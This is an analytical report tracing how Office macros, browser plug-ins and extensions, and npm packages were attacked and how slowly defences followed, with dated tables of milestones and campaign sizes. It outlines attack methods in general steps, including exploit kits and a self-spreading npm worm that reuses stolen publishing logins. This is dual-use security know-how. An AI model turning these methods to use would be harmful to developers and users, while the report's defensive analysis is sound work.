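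Szappanos found the new kind of attack at the end of January 2014 and had counted at least 75 variants by July. One document showed a blurred transaction report, with instructions to enable macros to read it and an arrow pointing to the button. The macro then downloaded a second program to do the stealing, which got around the limits that had put criminals off. Some of the downloaded programs were related to Zeus, which criminals used to steal banking details.

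Of the 74 documents Szappanos examined, 60 used the same method, and most of those had the same author name and creation date. A single person or group probably started most of the revival.

Others quickly copied it. Lifehacker Australia reported that the security company Sophos found macros in 6 percent of the document-based attacks it detected in June 2014 and in 28 percent in July. One month is too short a period to project from, but the change lasted. By November, criminals were using macros to spread the Dridex banking trojan and the TorrentLocker ransomware. Lagadec attributes to macros the initial break-ins in two attacks on Ukrainian power plants, in 2015 and 2016. He also reports that a single operation, Emotet, was still sending hundreds of thousands of emails a day with macros at the end of 2019.

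Grooten found it understandable that people clicked. Software often disabled features for security reasons, and people sometimes had to enable them just to print a downloaded document. They had learned that pressing the button was a normal part of opening a file.

Protected View, which Microsoft added in Office 2010, had the same weakness. It opens a document in a sandbox where the user can read it but macros can't run. This worked only as long as users stayed in Protected View, so attackers gave them a reason to leave. In 2016 Microsoft illustrated this with an invented employee called James, who receives a Word document by email. The document opens safely in Protected View, but a message at the top of the page tells him to leave Protected View to see the contents, and he does.

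Email filters helped only partly. Check Point Research collected hundreds of thousands of these documents from 2015 onwards, and many were undetected by every antivirus product on the scanning site VirusTotal when the researchers found them. Attackers also slightly altered the pictures of instructions so that people could still read them but text-recognition software couldn't.

### The administrator block of 2016

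In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting in Office 2016 that blocked macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. In one example, an employee named James opens such a file in Word with the setting on and leaves Protected View. Word tells him that his administrator has blocked the macros, and he can't enable them from inside the document. He becomes suspicious and calls the IT department.

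Microsoft reported at the time that 98 percent of threats aimed at Office used macros. The figure came from detections by its email security service, so it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded. Microsoft later reported that customers' main request was for the same setting in Office 2013, so at least some organisations wanted it badly.

The setting was off until an administrator turned it on, and many users have no administrator. Check Point Research gives the example of a 17-year-old whose only protection is a free antivirus program, and argues that only a change in Microsoft's software could protect someone like her.

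### The default block of 2022

Microsoft announced that change on February 7, 2022. It relies on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. When someone opens a labelled document containing macros, Office shows a red bar with a link to an explanation and no button for enabling the macros. A user who wants to run them has to save the file, open its properties in Windows and tick a box marked "unblock".

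Users could still override the block, but attackers now had to talk them through several unfamiliar steps. Users who followed the link would also learn that they don't need macros just to read a document, which contradicted the usual lure.

The rollout began in April. In early July Microsoft withdrew the block, citing user feedback, and promised to bring it back. Ducklin concluded that many companies relied on macros from outside and weren't ready to change how they worked. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reports that some of Microsoft's clients complained about the block, and that dropping it caused a backlash from security experts. The rollout resumed on July 27, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022).

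Even then, the announced protection covered only Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word on Windows, leaving out Macs and phones. Users of older versions had to wait longer for it.

### What attackers did next

Attackers started to move away from macros before the block was fully in place. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) compared email campaigns from October 2021, when Microsoft announced a block on an older type of Excel macro, to June 2022. Macro use fell by about 66 percent, while campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent. A container file, such as a ZIP archive, holds other files, and a shortcut can start a program when clicked.

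This is substitution, in which attackers move to another route after a defence closes the first. Containers were attractive because the Mark of the Web sometimes stayed on the container and did not pass to the files inside. Wixey demonstrated this in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* with a Word document inside a downloaded archive. Windows marked the archive but not the extracted document, so Office would treat the document as a local file. Attackers could also put a malicious program in the container instead of a document.

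Proofpoint's two percentages are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the total number of attacks. Suppose there were 100 macro campaigns and 20 container or shortcut campaigns at the start. Macro campaigns would have fallen to 34 and the others would have risen to 55, so the total would have fallen from 120 to 89. If there were 60 container or shortcut campaigns at the start instead, they would have risen to 165, and the total would have risen from 160 to 199.

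Large groups can also distort the figures. Use of the older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind Emotet was unusually busy that month. But the shift involved many groups, and at least 10 of those that Proofpoint tracks began using shortcut files after February 2022.

Sophos's data show a similar but weaker shift. Wixey reports that detections of common Office formats fell between April and September 2022, while detections of disk images, one kind of container, rose to a peak in July. Detections of ordinary archives such as ZIP files hardly changed until they spiked in September. Wixey thought it was too early to call the shift permanent, and some makers of archive software were already starting to pass the label on to the files inside.

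Check Point Research had argued in February 2022 that the block could do lasting good even if attackers found ways around it. Its example was a small-time criminal who resented paying for tools and might give up if macro attacks became more expensive. Proofpoint's campaign counts can't test this because they don't record whether attackers quit.

By 2025 another common method, ClickFix, needed no attachment. A web page shows a false error message or a fake CAPTCHA, then tells the visitor to paste a command into their computer and run it. Like the macro documents of 2014, ClickFix depends on persuading someone to follow instructions. The Proofpoint and Sophos comparisons stop in 2022, so the share of attacks that still use macros in 2026 should be recorded as "unknown".

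### The dates and the lags

| Milestone | Date for Office macros | Time after Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Release | By December 1994 | Before |
| Wide use | By 1995 | Before or about the same time |
| First demonstration | December 1994 (DMV) | 7 months before |
| First attack in the wild | July 1995 (Concept) | – |
| First mass event | By June 1996 (Concept) | Less than 1 year |
| First warning | By January 1997 (Word 7.0a) | At most 18 months |
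| First administrator control | 1999 (Office 2000 on Windows NT) | 4 years |
| Default block, unsigned macros in Word | 1999 (Word 2000) | 4 years |
| First attack for profit | By January 2014 | At most 18.5 years |
| Default block, files from the internet | July 2022 | 27 years |
| Removal | Not yet (June 2026) | More than 30 years |

A mass event needs only thousands of affected machines, and Concept reached that level much sooner than Melissa, the more obvious choice for the first mass event. Respondents to the 1997 survey recalled 11,481 Concept infections in the first half of 1996, at just 300 sites. Even if they overestimated by half, the total would still be in the thousands. Using Melissa would give a lag of three years and eight months. Its date is better for measuring how long it took before a macro virus could spread across the world in days.

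Microsoft took four years to ship a default block in one major program and 27 years to block macros from the internet by default across the main Office programs. The longer lag includes more than a decade in which macro attacks were rare and Microsoft had little reason to act. After macro attacks revived in January 2014, Microsoft took eight and a half years to ship the broader block.

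## Browser plug-ins and extensions

Microsoft restricted Office macros but never removed them. Browser makers removed plug-ins entirely after more than a decade of attacks, but they kept extensions and have tried to police them, with mixed results.

### How plug-ins exposed people to attack

Netscape added plug-ins to its Navigator browser in 1995, and Microsoft followed in 1996 with ActiveX controls for Internet Explorer. An ActiveX control was an ordinary Windows program that a web page could ask the browser to install, and once running it could do anything the user could. Internet Explorer showed who had signed the control and asked the user whether to install it. That same year the programmer Fred McLain showed that this gave users little protection. His control, Exploder, was properly signed and shut down the visitor's computer.

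Java and Flash were meant to be safer because their plug-ins restricted what untrusted code could do. A Flash game could draw on the screen but couldn't normally read the user's files. These restrictions held only as long as the plug-ins had no serious bugs, and researchers and criminals kept finding new bugs in both.

By 2004 companies were using ActiveX prompts to install adware, software that makes money by showing unwanted advertisements. Criminals then found a method that needed no prompt at all. An exploit kit is a ready-made set of attacks on browsers and plug-ins, which its maker sells or rents to other criminals. Two early kits, WebAttacker and MPack, appeared in 2006. An attack with a kit usually went like this:

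1. The attacker hides a link to the kit in a hacked website or an advertisement.
2. Someone visits the site, and the browser loads the kit's page in an invisible frame.
3. A script on that page checks which plug-ins the visitor has, and which versions.
4. The kit sends an attack on a known flaw in one of them, usually one the visitor hasn't updated.
5. The attack breaks out of the plug-in's limits and installs malicious software.

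Visitors to a hacked site could be infected without clicking on anything, even on a site they used every day. In June 2007 attackers planted links to the MPack exploit kit in thousands of Italian websites. Criminals with little technical skill could rent Blackhole, a kit launched in 2010, as a complete service. Attackers targeted Java most often for the next few years. In 2012 the Flashback malware used a Java flaw to infect about 600,000 Macs, whose owners had mostly assumed they weren't at risk.

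### Click-to-play

With click-to-play, the browser leaves an empty box where the plug-in's content would appear and loads the content only if the user clicks the box. Mozilla made this the default for Java in Firefox 26, released in December 2013.

Click-to-play, which blocks plug-in content until the user clicks on it, looks much like the "Enable Content" button in Office. That button failed badly, but click-to-play worked better against exploit kits. A malicious document could give the user a reason to press the button, whereas a kit's page loaded in an invisible frame, so visitors to a hacked news site saw no box to click. Attackers could still have built pages with a lure, but they would have lost the kit's main advantage, which was needing no cooperation from the victim.

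Kit makers moved from Java to Flash, which most browsers still ran automatically. In July 2015 a hacker published the files of the surveillance company Hacking Team, including details of Flash flaws that Adobe didn't know about, and kit makers were using one of them within days. Some criminals may also have moved to Office. Russian police arrested Blackhole's author in October 2013, and the new wave of macro attacks began in January 2014. The timing is consistent with criminals switching from one product to another, but it can't show that the same people were involved.

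### Why browser makers could remove plug-ins

Google announced in September 2013 that Chrome would drop the plug-in interface inherited from Netscape. Chrome turned the interface off by default in April 2015 and removed it that September. Flash kept working because Chrome came with its own version, built on a newer interface with a stronger sandbox. In July 2017 Adobe and the main browser makers jointly announced that Flash would end in 2020. Chrome began blocking Flash by default in July 2019, Adobe stopped supporting it on December 31, 2020, and Chrome removed it in January 2021.

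Browsers could drop plug-ins largely because websites no longer needed them. By then, browsers could play video, draw animations and run games on their own. Apple had never allowed Flash on the iPhone, so sites that wanted iPhone users already had to work without it. Google reported that 80 percent of desktop Chrome users visited a page with Flash each day in 2014, but only 17 percent did in 2017.

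The other reason was that four companies controlled nearly all the browsers people used, and those browsers updated themselves. If the companies agreed on a date for dropping plug-ins, a website owner who objected had no practical alternative. Microsoft lacked this control over macros because they belonged to its paying customers, who could complain, as they did in 2022.

Plug-ins lasted longer where sites had no replacement for them. South Korean banks and shops relied on ActiveX for payments and identity checks well into the 2010s, partly because government rules had encouraged it. Microsoft Edge still offers a compatibility mode that runs ActiveX controls for companies with old internal websites.

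### Extensions and the store

Google released extensions to all Chrome users in January 2010, with a more careful security design than earlier browsers had. Each extension had to list the permissions it needed, such as access to cookies or to particular websites. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) explains that this design limits the damage if someone exploits a bug in an honest developer's extension. It doesn't address developers who are dishonest from the start.

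Attackers were using malicious extensions by March 2012, when the security company Kaspersky described some that posted spam on Facebook. Thousands of people had installed them from Google's Chrome Web Store, so the attack also meets the definition of a mass event.

Many other malicious extensions never passed through the store. Malware already on a computer could add them to Chrome without telling the user, a practice called sideloading. Google ended silent installation in February 2013 with Chrome 25, which asked for the user's consent first. In May 2014 it began requiring every extension to be in the store. Kapravelos and colleagues note that malware in full control of a machine could still force an installation, but ordinary adware makers now had to submit their extensions for review.

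The problem continued after the ban. In *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*, DeKoven, Savage and colleagues found more than 1,700 malicious extensions on Facebook users' devices in six weeks. They counted each version with different code as a separate extension, so the number of campaigns was probably much smaller.

### How many extensions are malicious

Malicious extensions are hard to find by testing because many do nothing until the browser opens a particular page. Kapravelos and colleagues built Hulk, a tool that ran each extension in a monitored browser and opened special pages that created whatever the extension looked for. If an extension searched for an advertising frame to replace, the page supplied one. Hulk also simulated visits to a million web addresses to trigger code that ran only on particular sites.

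Hulk tested 48,332 extensions, nearly all from the Chrome Web Store, and classed 130 (0.3 percent) as malicious and 4,712 (about 10 percent) as suspicious. Most of the suspicious ones either loaded extra code from a server or made web requests that failed, neither of which proves malice by itself. But this group included a shopping assistant, installed in 5.6 million browsers, that injected code into every page its users visited. Much of the abuse was commercial. Some extensions replaced a website's advertisements with their own, and others claimed commissions on purchases they had played no part in.

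Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015) reported in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* that Google had detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10 percent of all extensions submitted. They estimated that their system, WebEval, caught 96.5 percent of malicious extensions.

The two studies' results differ by a factor of more than thirty, but both can be right, because Google counted what people submitted while Hulk mostly tested what was still in the store. Suppose a store receives 1,000 extensions a month and 100 of them are malicious. Reviewers remove 95 of those immediately, and the other five last a year each. If honest extensions stay for two years, the store will eventually hold about 21,600 honest extensions and 60 malicious ones. A researcher who tested all of them would find that 0.3 percent were malicious, although 10 percent of submissions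 were. Any study of a registry has to make clear whether it measures submissions or what remains in the registry.

Google removed half of the malicious extensions within 25 minutes of their creation, but fewer than 100 that escaped immediate detection reached more than 50 million users. Typical removal speed is therefore a poor guide to harm, because a few detection failures account for most of the victims.

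#### The store from 2020 to 2023

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) used daily records of the store to study extensions that Google removed between July 2020 and May 2023. Google removed 10,426 of them for containing malware. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. One extension, TeleApp, stayed in the store for eight and a half years.

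Jagpal and colleagues reported 25 minutes and Hsu and colleagues 380 days, but some of the gap comes from their methods, so a forecaster who compares the two could overestimate how much review has slowed. The 25 minutes is a median that includes extensions Google caught almost at once, while the 380 days is an average, which a few very old cases can pull upwards. Hsu and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But the figure could be too high in some cases, since many extensions could load new code from a server and turn malicious long after their last update.

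The extensions removed for malware had 280 million users in total. That figure counts some people more than once, because Hsu and colleagues couldn't tell when the same person had installed several of these extensions. A few developers had a large effect on the counts. One had 1,041 extensions removed for malware, a tenth of all such removals, and many were nearly identical wallpapers for new browser tabs.

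User ratings were little help in spotting malicious extensions, because the median among rated extensions was almost exactly five stars for both malicious and harmless ones. Google also seems to have missed easy clues. Nine screenshot extensions shared the same background code, and Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, each on a different date between January and March 2023. Checking for copies of the code after the first removal would have found the other two sooner.

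#### Extensions for programmers

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has its own extension store. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite research that found suspicious behaviour in 5.6 percent of 52,000 VS Code extensions. They attribute this behaviour to negligence, so forecasters shouldn't use the figure as an attack rate. A VS Code extension can do more harm than a browser extension, though, because it runs outside a sandbox with full access to the programmer's files.

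### Manifest V3 and its long rollout

Reviewers can't check code that an extension downloads after the review. An extension's author can also have the server send clean code to Google and malicious code to everyone else. Kapravelos and colleagues therefore recommended in 2014 that extensions include all their code. Chrome could already update extensions automatically, so honest developers rarely needed to load code separately.

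Google adopted that rule in Manifest V3, a new format for extensions. It published the plan in 2018 and released the format in late 2020, but repeatedly postponed disabling the old one. Hsu and colleagues found that almost 62 percent of extensions still used the old format in July 2023. Chrome disabled old-format extensions for ordinary users in stages between October 2024 and July 2025. The process ended about 11 years after the recommendation and nearly five years after the new format's release.

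Part of the delay came from a dispute over ad blockers. Manifest V3 also restricted an interface that let extensions intercept and change web traffic, which malicious extensions had used to remove sites' security settings. Ad blockers relied on the same interface to stop advertisements from loading. In July 2023, five of the ten most popular extensions were content blockers. Their developers and users objected strongly, and many suspected Google of protecting its advertising business.

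Neglect was another obstacle, because someone had to convert each extension to the new format. Hsu and colleagues found that 60 percent of extensions had never been updated. Many of the developers had probably lost interest years before.

### When a trusted extension turns malicious

Review works best on a new extension from an unknown developer. An attacker can avoid that scrutiny by taking over an extension that people already trust. Chrome installs updates automatically and asks the user again only if the new version needs more powerful permissions. A popular extension usually has the permissions an attacker would want, so a malicious update usually won't trigger a new prompt.

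One way to take over an extension is to buy it. Kapravelos and colleagues cite reports from January 2014 that adware companies were already buying extensions. The Great Suspender, a memory-saving extension, later turned malicious after its developer sold it. The buyer pays for access to the existing users, who don't learn that the extension has a new owner.

Attackers can also steal access to a developer's account. *Hackean extensión de Chrome con más de 1 millón de usuarios* (Alta Densidad, 2017) reported that this happened in August 2017 to Chris Pederick, the developer of Web Developer, a Chrome extension with more than a million users. Pederick urged users to install a corrected version.

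#### Cyberhaven, December 2024

Attackers hijacked the Chrome extension of Cyberhaven, which sells software that stops company data from leaking. On December 24, 2024, an employee received an email that appeared to come from the Chrome Web Store and warned that Google was about to remove the extension. The email linked to a real Google page, where the employee approved an application with a harmless-sounding name. That approval let the attackers publish new versions of the extension without the employee's password, and the extra login check on the account didn't stop them.

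The attackers uploaded a malicious version, which passed Google's review and went live early on December 25. It looked for the login details of Facebook accounts, especially those that companies used to buy advertising. Cyberhaven's staff noticed late that day and replaced the extension within about an hour. By then the malicious version had been available to about 400,000 users for roughly a day.

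Cyberhaven was one of many targets. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) reports that the extensions the attackers altered had 2.6 million users in total.

#### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Some attackers publish a harmless extension, wait until users trust it, and then make it malicious. Some researchers call such extensions "sleeper agents". Malwarebytes' *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions* (2025) describes 18 extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores, some of which had been harmless for years. Several had verification badges, and the stores had featured some of them.

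Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that five extensions from a group known as ShadyPanda worked normally from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download new code every hour. This gave the group control over about 300,000 browsers. Most of the 4.3 million users had other ShadyPanda extensions, which collected their browsing history and were still doing so on December 1, 2025, according to ACS's *four million browsers infected with spyware*. Microsoft later told Tom's Guide (*Over 4 million users hit with spyware*) that it had removed the malicious extensions from the Edge store.

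A ban on downloaded code doesn't stop an attacker who puts all the malicious code in the extension's own update. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that one version of ModHeader contained a complete system, with an encryption key and an upload schedule, for collecting the names of the websites its users visited. The collection was off by default. ModHeader had 1.6 million downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many people, if any, had their data taken.

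The largest totals are even harder to interpret. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* covers extensions with 37 million downloads, but some only sent data over insecure connections. ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* (2026) adds that at least 153 began sending out browsing history and searches as soon as the user installed them. Tuckner (2026), in *Searchjacked*, found 319 extensions, with 13.4 million users, that redirected searches and earned referral payments from Yahoo and Bing.

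Smaller campaigns can do more damage to each victim. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) describes 19 extensions with a tiny fraction of the search campaign's users, but losing a cryptocurrency wallet harms a user much more than having searches redirected.

The table also includes a campaign that GitLab discovered in February 2025. Cyber Security News' *16 Malicious Chrome Extensions Infected Over 3.2 Million Users* describes it as advertising fraud and manipulation of search results.

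| Reported | Campaign | Users or downloads | Did trusted extensions turn malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Cyberhaven and others | 2.6 million users | Yes, after attackers stole access |
| February 2025 | GitLab's discovery | 3.2 million users | Yes |
| July 2025 | 18 "sleeper" extensions | Over 2 million installs | Yes, in some cases |
| December 2025 | ShadyPanda | 4.3 million users | Yes, through updates |
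| February 2026 | Over 300 extensions leaking or taking data | 37 million downloads | Unknown |
| July 2026 | ModHeader | 1.6 million downloads | Yes, though collection was off |
| September 2026 | Cryptocurrency theft | 80,000 users | Apparently |
| October 2026 | Search hijacking | 13.4 million users | Unknown |

Extension campaigns have been very large for over a decade, and their user counts don't show a clear upward trend. A single suspicious extension had 5.6 million users in 2014, and by 2015 the few that Google's early checks missed had reached more than 50 million. The increase from 2.6 million users in December 2024 to 13.4 million in October 2026 is therefore a poor basis for forecasting fivefold growth every two years.

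### The dates and the lags

The earliest attacks on both technologies have only latest possible dates, so the table counts from release.

| Milestone | Browser plug-ins | Years after release | Chrome extensions | Years after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1995 (Netscape) | – | January 2010 | – |
| Wide use | 1996 | 1 | By 2012 | 2 |
| First demonstration | 1996 (Exploder) | 1 | By 2012 | At most 2 |
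| First attack in the wild | By 2004 | At most 9 | By March 2012 | At most 2 |
| First attack for profit | By 2004 (adware) | At most 9 | By January 2014 | At most 4 |
| First mass event | By June 2007 (MPack) | At most 12 | By March 2012 | At most 2 |
| First warning | 1996 (ActiveX prompt) | 1 | January 2010 (permissions) | 0 |
| First administrator control | 1997 (Internet Explorer 4) | 2 | December 2010 | 1 |
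| Default block | December 2013 (Java in Firefox); July 2019 (Flash in Chrome) | 18; 24 | February 2013 (silent installs); May 2014 (installs from outside the store) | 3; 4 |
| Removal | September 2015 (old interface in Chrome); January 2021 (Flash) | 20; 25 | Not yet (December 2026) | More than 16 |

As early as 2006, Internet Explorer 7 disabled many ActiveX controls already on the computer until the user allowed them. It did not disable controls that people had chosen to install, including Flash, so 2006 would be a misleading start date for the default blocking of plug-ins in general.

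Measuring each delay from the first attack makes these histories easier to compare with Office. Browser makers took at least nine years to block Java by default and at least 16 to remove Flash. Google blocked silent extension installs at least 11 months after the first known attack, and extension installs from outside the store at least two years and two months after. These delays are much shorter than the 27 years Microsoft took to block macros from the internet.

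The short lags apply only to extensions that arrive without the user's consent or from outside the store. Once a user has installed an extension from the store, Chrome lets it act immediately and update itself. The default block for store extensions should therefore be recorded as "not yet", more than 14 years after the first known attack. Manifest V3 limited what these extensions can do, but that restriction took at least 13 years to reach all ordinary users, and an attacker with a developer's account can still send them a malicious update.

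## npm packages

Google reviews an extension before anyone can install it from the Chrome Web Store. npm, which launched in January 2010, made new packages available immediately and without review until July 2026. npm also gave attackers more reach, because installing one package can bring in code from hundreds of strangers.

### Why one install runs so much code

Dependencies add up quickly. Suppose a package for resizing photos uses five others, each of those uses five more, and each of those uses another five. Installing it brings in 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 packages. Real packages share many dependencies, which lowers the total, but a website built from a few dozen packages can easily end up with several hundred.

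npm also accepts updates automatically. A project that starts with version 6.1.20 of a package will normally accept 6.1.24 when it appears, though not 7.0.0, because a new first number means that the update may break things. Bug fixes arrive this way without any work, and so do malicious versions. Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, explains that the systems companies use to build their software often fetch such updates. An infected package can therefore enter a product even though nobody at the company chose it or changed any code. A lockfile, which records exact versions, prevents this until someone updates it.

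Until npm version 12, any of these packages could also run an install script. In *npm hydra worm disclosure*, Saccone argued that installing a package was therefore no safer than running a script straight from a website, although most developers thought it was safer. *Defeating the npm worm* (2016) adds that npm saved the developer's login in a file on the computer, which an install script could read and use to publish packages in the developer's name.

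### A worm described in 2016

In January 2016 Saccone sent npm a working example of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. In general terms, such a worm works like this:

1. A developer installs an infected package, and its install script runs.
2. The script finds the developer's saved npm login.
3. It uses the login to list every package the developer is allowed to publish.
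4. It adds the infected code to each of them and publishes the results as small bug fixes.
5. Other projects accept the bug fixes automatically, and the script runs on their developers' computers.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published Saccone's timeline, which shows that npm took four days to confirm that install scripts were meant to work this way. npm didn't intend to change them. It argued to CERT/CC that any measure short of disabling the scripts would mean endlessly guessing what each one would do. If a worm appeared, npm planned to halt all publishing and then restore the last good versions. In *Package install scripts vulnerability*, npm acknowledged that a package could spread in this way and that it couldn't guarantee the safety of packages in its registry.

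Users could turn scripts off themselves. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that even then, a dependency fetched through Git, a system for storing source code, could run code during installation.

Saccone had also asked npm to make logins expire and to require two-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) for publishing. npm took years to do either.

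### From imitated names to stolen accounts

The earliest clear attack in the wild relied on typing mistakes. On July 19, 2017, a user called hacktask published packages whose names closely resembled popular ones, such as "crossenv" for "cross-env". The "crossenv" package sent the installer's environment variables, which often include passwords, to the attacker. npm learned of it from a user on August 1 and removed about 40 packages. CNCF TAG Security's *HackTask* counts 38 packages and at least 700 downloads. npm had already seen a few deliberate imitations, so the first attack may have happened before July 2017.

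Attackers reached many more people by taking over packages that developers already trusted. In July 2018 an attacker used a stolen account to publish a version of eslint-scope that collected npm logins. Saccone's worm would have needed the same logins, but the malicious eslint-scope did not spread by itself. Within days npm found two imitations, neither in a popular package.

In the event-stream attack later that year, the attacker gained the right to publish the package without stealing an account. The maintainer, who no longer used event-stream, gave that right to a stranger who offered to help. The stranger added a dependency that later carried code for stealing from users of a bitcoin wallet called Copay. Developers were downloading event-stream nearly two million times a week, but about six weeks passed before anyone noticed the malicious code. npm published its report on the attack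 on November 27, 2018. The total loss is unknown.

In October 2021 attackers took over the account behind ua-parser-js and published three versions that installed password-stealing and cryptocurrency-mining software. The versions were available for about four hours. In November attackers took over two more packages, coa and rc. GitHub (2021), which had bought npm the year before, reported that it had responded to some recent takeovers in as little as ten minutes.

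On September 8, 2025, a phishing email gave attackers access to the account of Josh Junon, who maintained chalk, debug and other packages. BeyondMachines' *Major NPM supply chain attack compromises 18 popular packages, injects cryptocurrency-stealing malware* puts their combined downloads at more than 2.6 billion a week. Yet Decipher (2025) reports that maintainers noticed within hours and that the wallets linked to the campaign held only a couple of hundred dollars.

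Weekly downloads measure a package's normal traffic, not the number of people who received the malicious version. They also count the same computer many times. TechRepublic's *Malware Injected Into Code Packages That Get 2 Billion+ Downloads Each Week* lists 371 million weekly downloads for ansi-styles and 300 million for chalk. Chalk used ansi-styles at the time, so many installs counted towards both figures.

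### Shai-Hulud

GitHub learned of the first npm worm, Shai-Hulud, on September 14, 2025. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads containing known signs of the worm. Shai-Hulud spread much as Saccone had described, but it also collected other credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories.

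Attackers had everything they needed to build an npm worm by 2016, but the first didn't appear until 2025. A likely reason for the delay is that a worm attracts attention, while a criminal who steals quietly from one package can carry on for weeks. By 2025, developers' computers and build systems also held keys to cloud services, which made even a few hours of spreading worthwhile. All the later worms collected such keys, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

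Once the first worm had worked, others followed quickly:

| Date | Attack | Way in | Packages | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shai-Hulud | Stolen accounts | More than 500 | Unknown |
| November 2025 | Shai-Hulud 2.0 | Unknown | 796 | Unknown |
| May 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud, TanStack wave | Flaws in an automated release system | 42, then more than 170 | About 20 minutes |
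| August 2026 | ChainDrop | Stolen GitHub account | 444 to at least 868 | 43 minutes |
| October 2026 | Tensorlake | Maintainer's identity | 1 | Minutes |

The count for Shai-Hulud 2.0 comes from the security company Datadog, as cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The worm could also destroy the user's files if it failed to spread or send out what it had stolen, but Datadog's analysis doesn't show how often this happened. The money lost in all five attacks should be recorded as "unknown", partly because thieves can use a stolen credential months later.

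Attackers could build on each other's code, and some hardly changed it. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud released its code, and that a new wave needs only one more stolen account to start. In May 2026, an attacker used a stolen account to publish 639 malicious versions of packages in the @antv collection within an hour. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that exactly the same payload reappeared in four packages in September, 111 days later.

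The waves haven't grown steadily larger, and it's unclear whether they have become more frequent. There were two in the last three and a half months of 2025 and between four and seven in the first eleven months of 2026, depending on whether linked attacks are counted separately. At most, the monthly rate rose slightly. An epidemic model of one worm's spread therefore wouldn't predict how often new worms appear.

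#### ChainDrop, hour by hour

ChainDrop shows how little time defenders have. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, gives this timeline for August 4, in UTC:

- 09:35: The attacker's version of keyv, a data-storage package, appears on npm.
- 09:38: The worm starts infecting packages that belong to other people.
- 10:17: Someone posts the first public alarm.
- 10:39: npm starts removing infected versions.
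- 13:20: The count reaches 444 packages and 2,212 versions.

At least 397 of the 444 packages were infected after the public alarm. In 2016 npm had planned to halt publishing as soon as it identified a worm, but infected packages kept appearing for three hours. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the TanStack attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. According to devtake, an outside researcher reported them after about 20 minutes. Detection took less than an hour, down from six weeks for event-stream, but still came too late to stop the publishing.

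Organisations that tracked ChainDrop disagree about its size. Microsoft found more than 400 packages. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports that the security company Aikido found at least 868 packages but about 1,380 versions, far fewer versions than Likhith reports. Trent mentions later totals of more than 1,300 packages. That figure may count versions rather than packages, since CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives the same number for versions. Anyone measuring growth should use the same tracker and unit for every wave.

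CSA Singapore also puts the packages' combined downloads at 2 billion a month. Likhith's figures for the 11 packages where the attack began add up to about 515 million downloads a week, or roughly 2.2 billion a month, so the other 433 packages added very little. Even the figure for keyv, the most popular of the 11, exaggerates the danger, because the malicious version was 6.0.0 and npm would not normally upgrade a project from version 5 to version 6 automatically.

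### How common malicious packages are

The best registry-wide rate of malicious packages comes from GitHub, which owns npm. *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub* reports that people publish more than 30,000 packages on npm each day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, about 0.7 to 3 percent of published packages are malicious. By comparison, nearly 10 percent of the Chrome extensions submitted up to 2015 were malicious.

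This rate is a poor measure of harm. GitHub explained in 2021 that attackers publish most malware from their own accounts and few people install it, while takeovers of popular packages are rarer but reach far more people. The two kinds of attack should therefore be counted separately.

GitHub's rate can't show growth either, because it covers only one period. The yearly counts for 2017 to 2025 should be listed as "unknown" until they can be taken from a source that used the same method throughout. The difference between the 40 packages of 2017 and today's hundreds a day isn't reliable evidence of explosive growth, because the earlier number covers one campaign that a user happened to notice, while the later one comes from automatic scanning of every package.

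### The registry's defences

Most of npm's strongest defences date from after Shai-Hulud:

| Date | Defence | Required or on by default? | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Two-factor login | No | Unknown |
| Early 2022 | Two-factor login for maintainers of top packages | Yes | Account takeovers, including ua-parser-js |
| April 2023 | Provenance records | No | Unknown |
| July 2025 | Trusted publishing | No | No single incident |
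| October 2025 | Shorter lives for new publishing tokens | Yes | Shai-Hulud and other takeovers |
| February 2026 | Optional waiting period in npm | No | Unknown |
| May 2026 | Staged publishing | No | The worms |
| July 2026 | Install scripts off | Yes | The worms |
| July 2026 | Three-day wait in Dependabot | Yes | The worms |
| July 2026 | Malware scanning before release | Yes | The worms |
| January 2027 (planned) | No direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor login | Yes | The worms |

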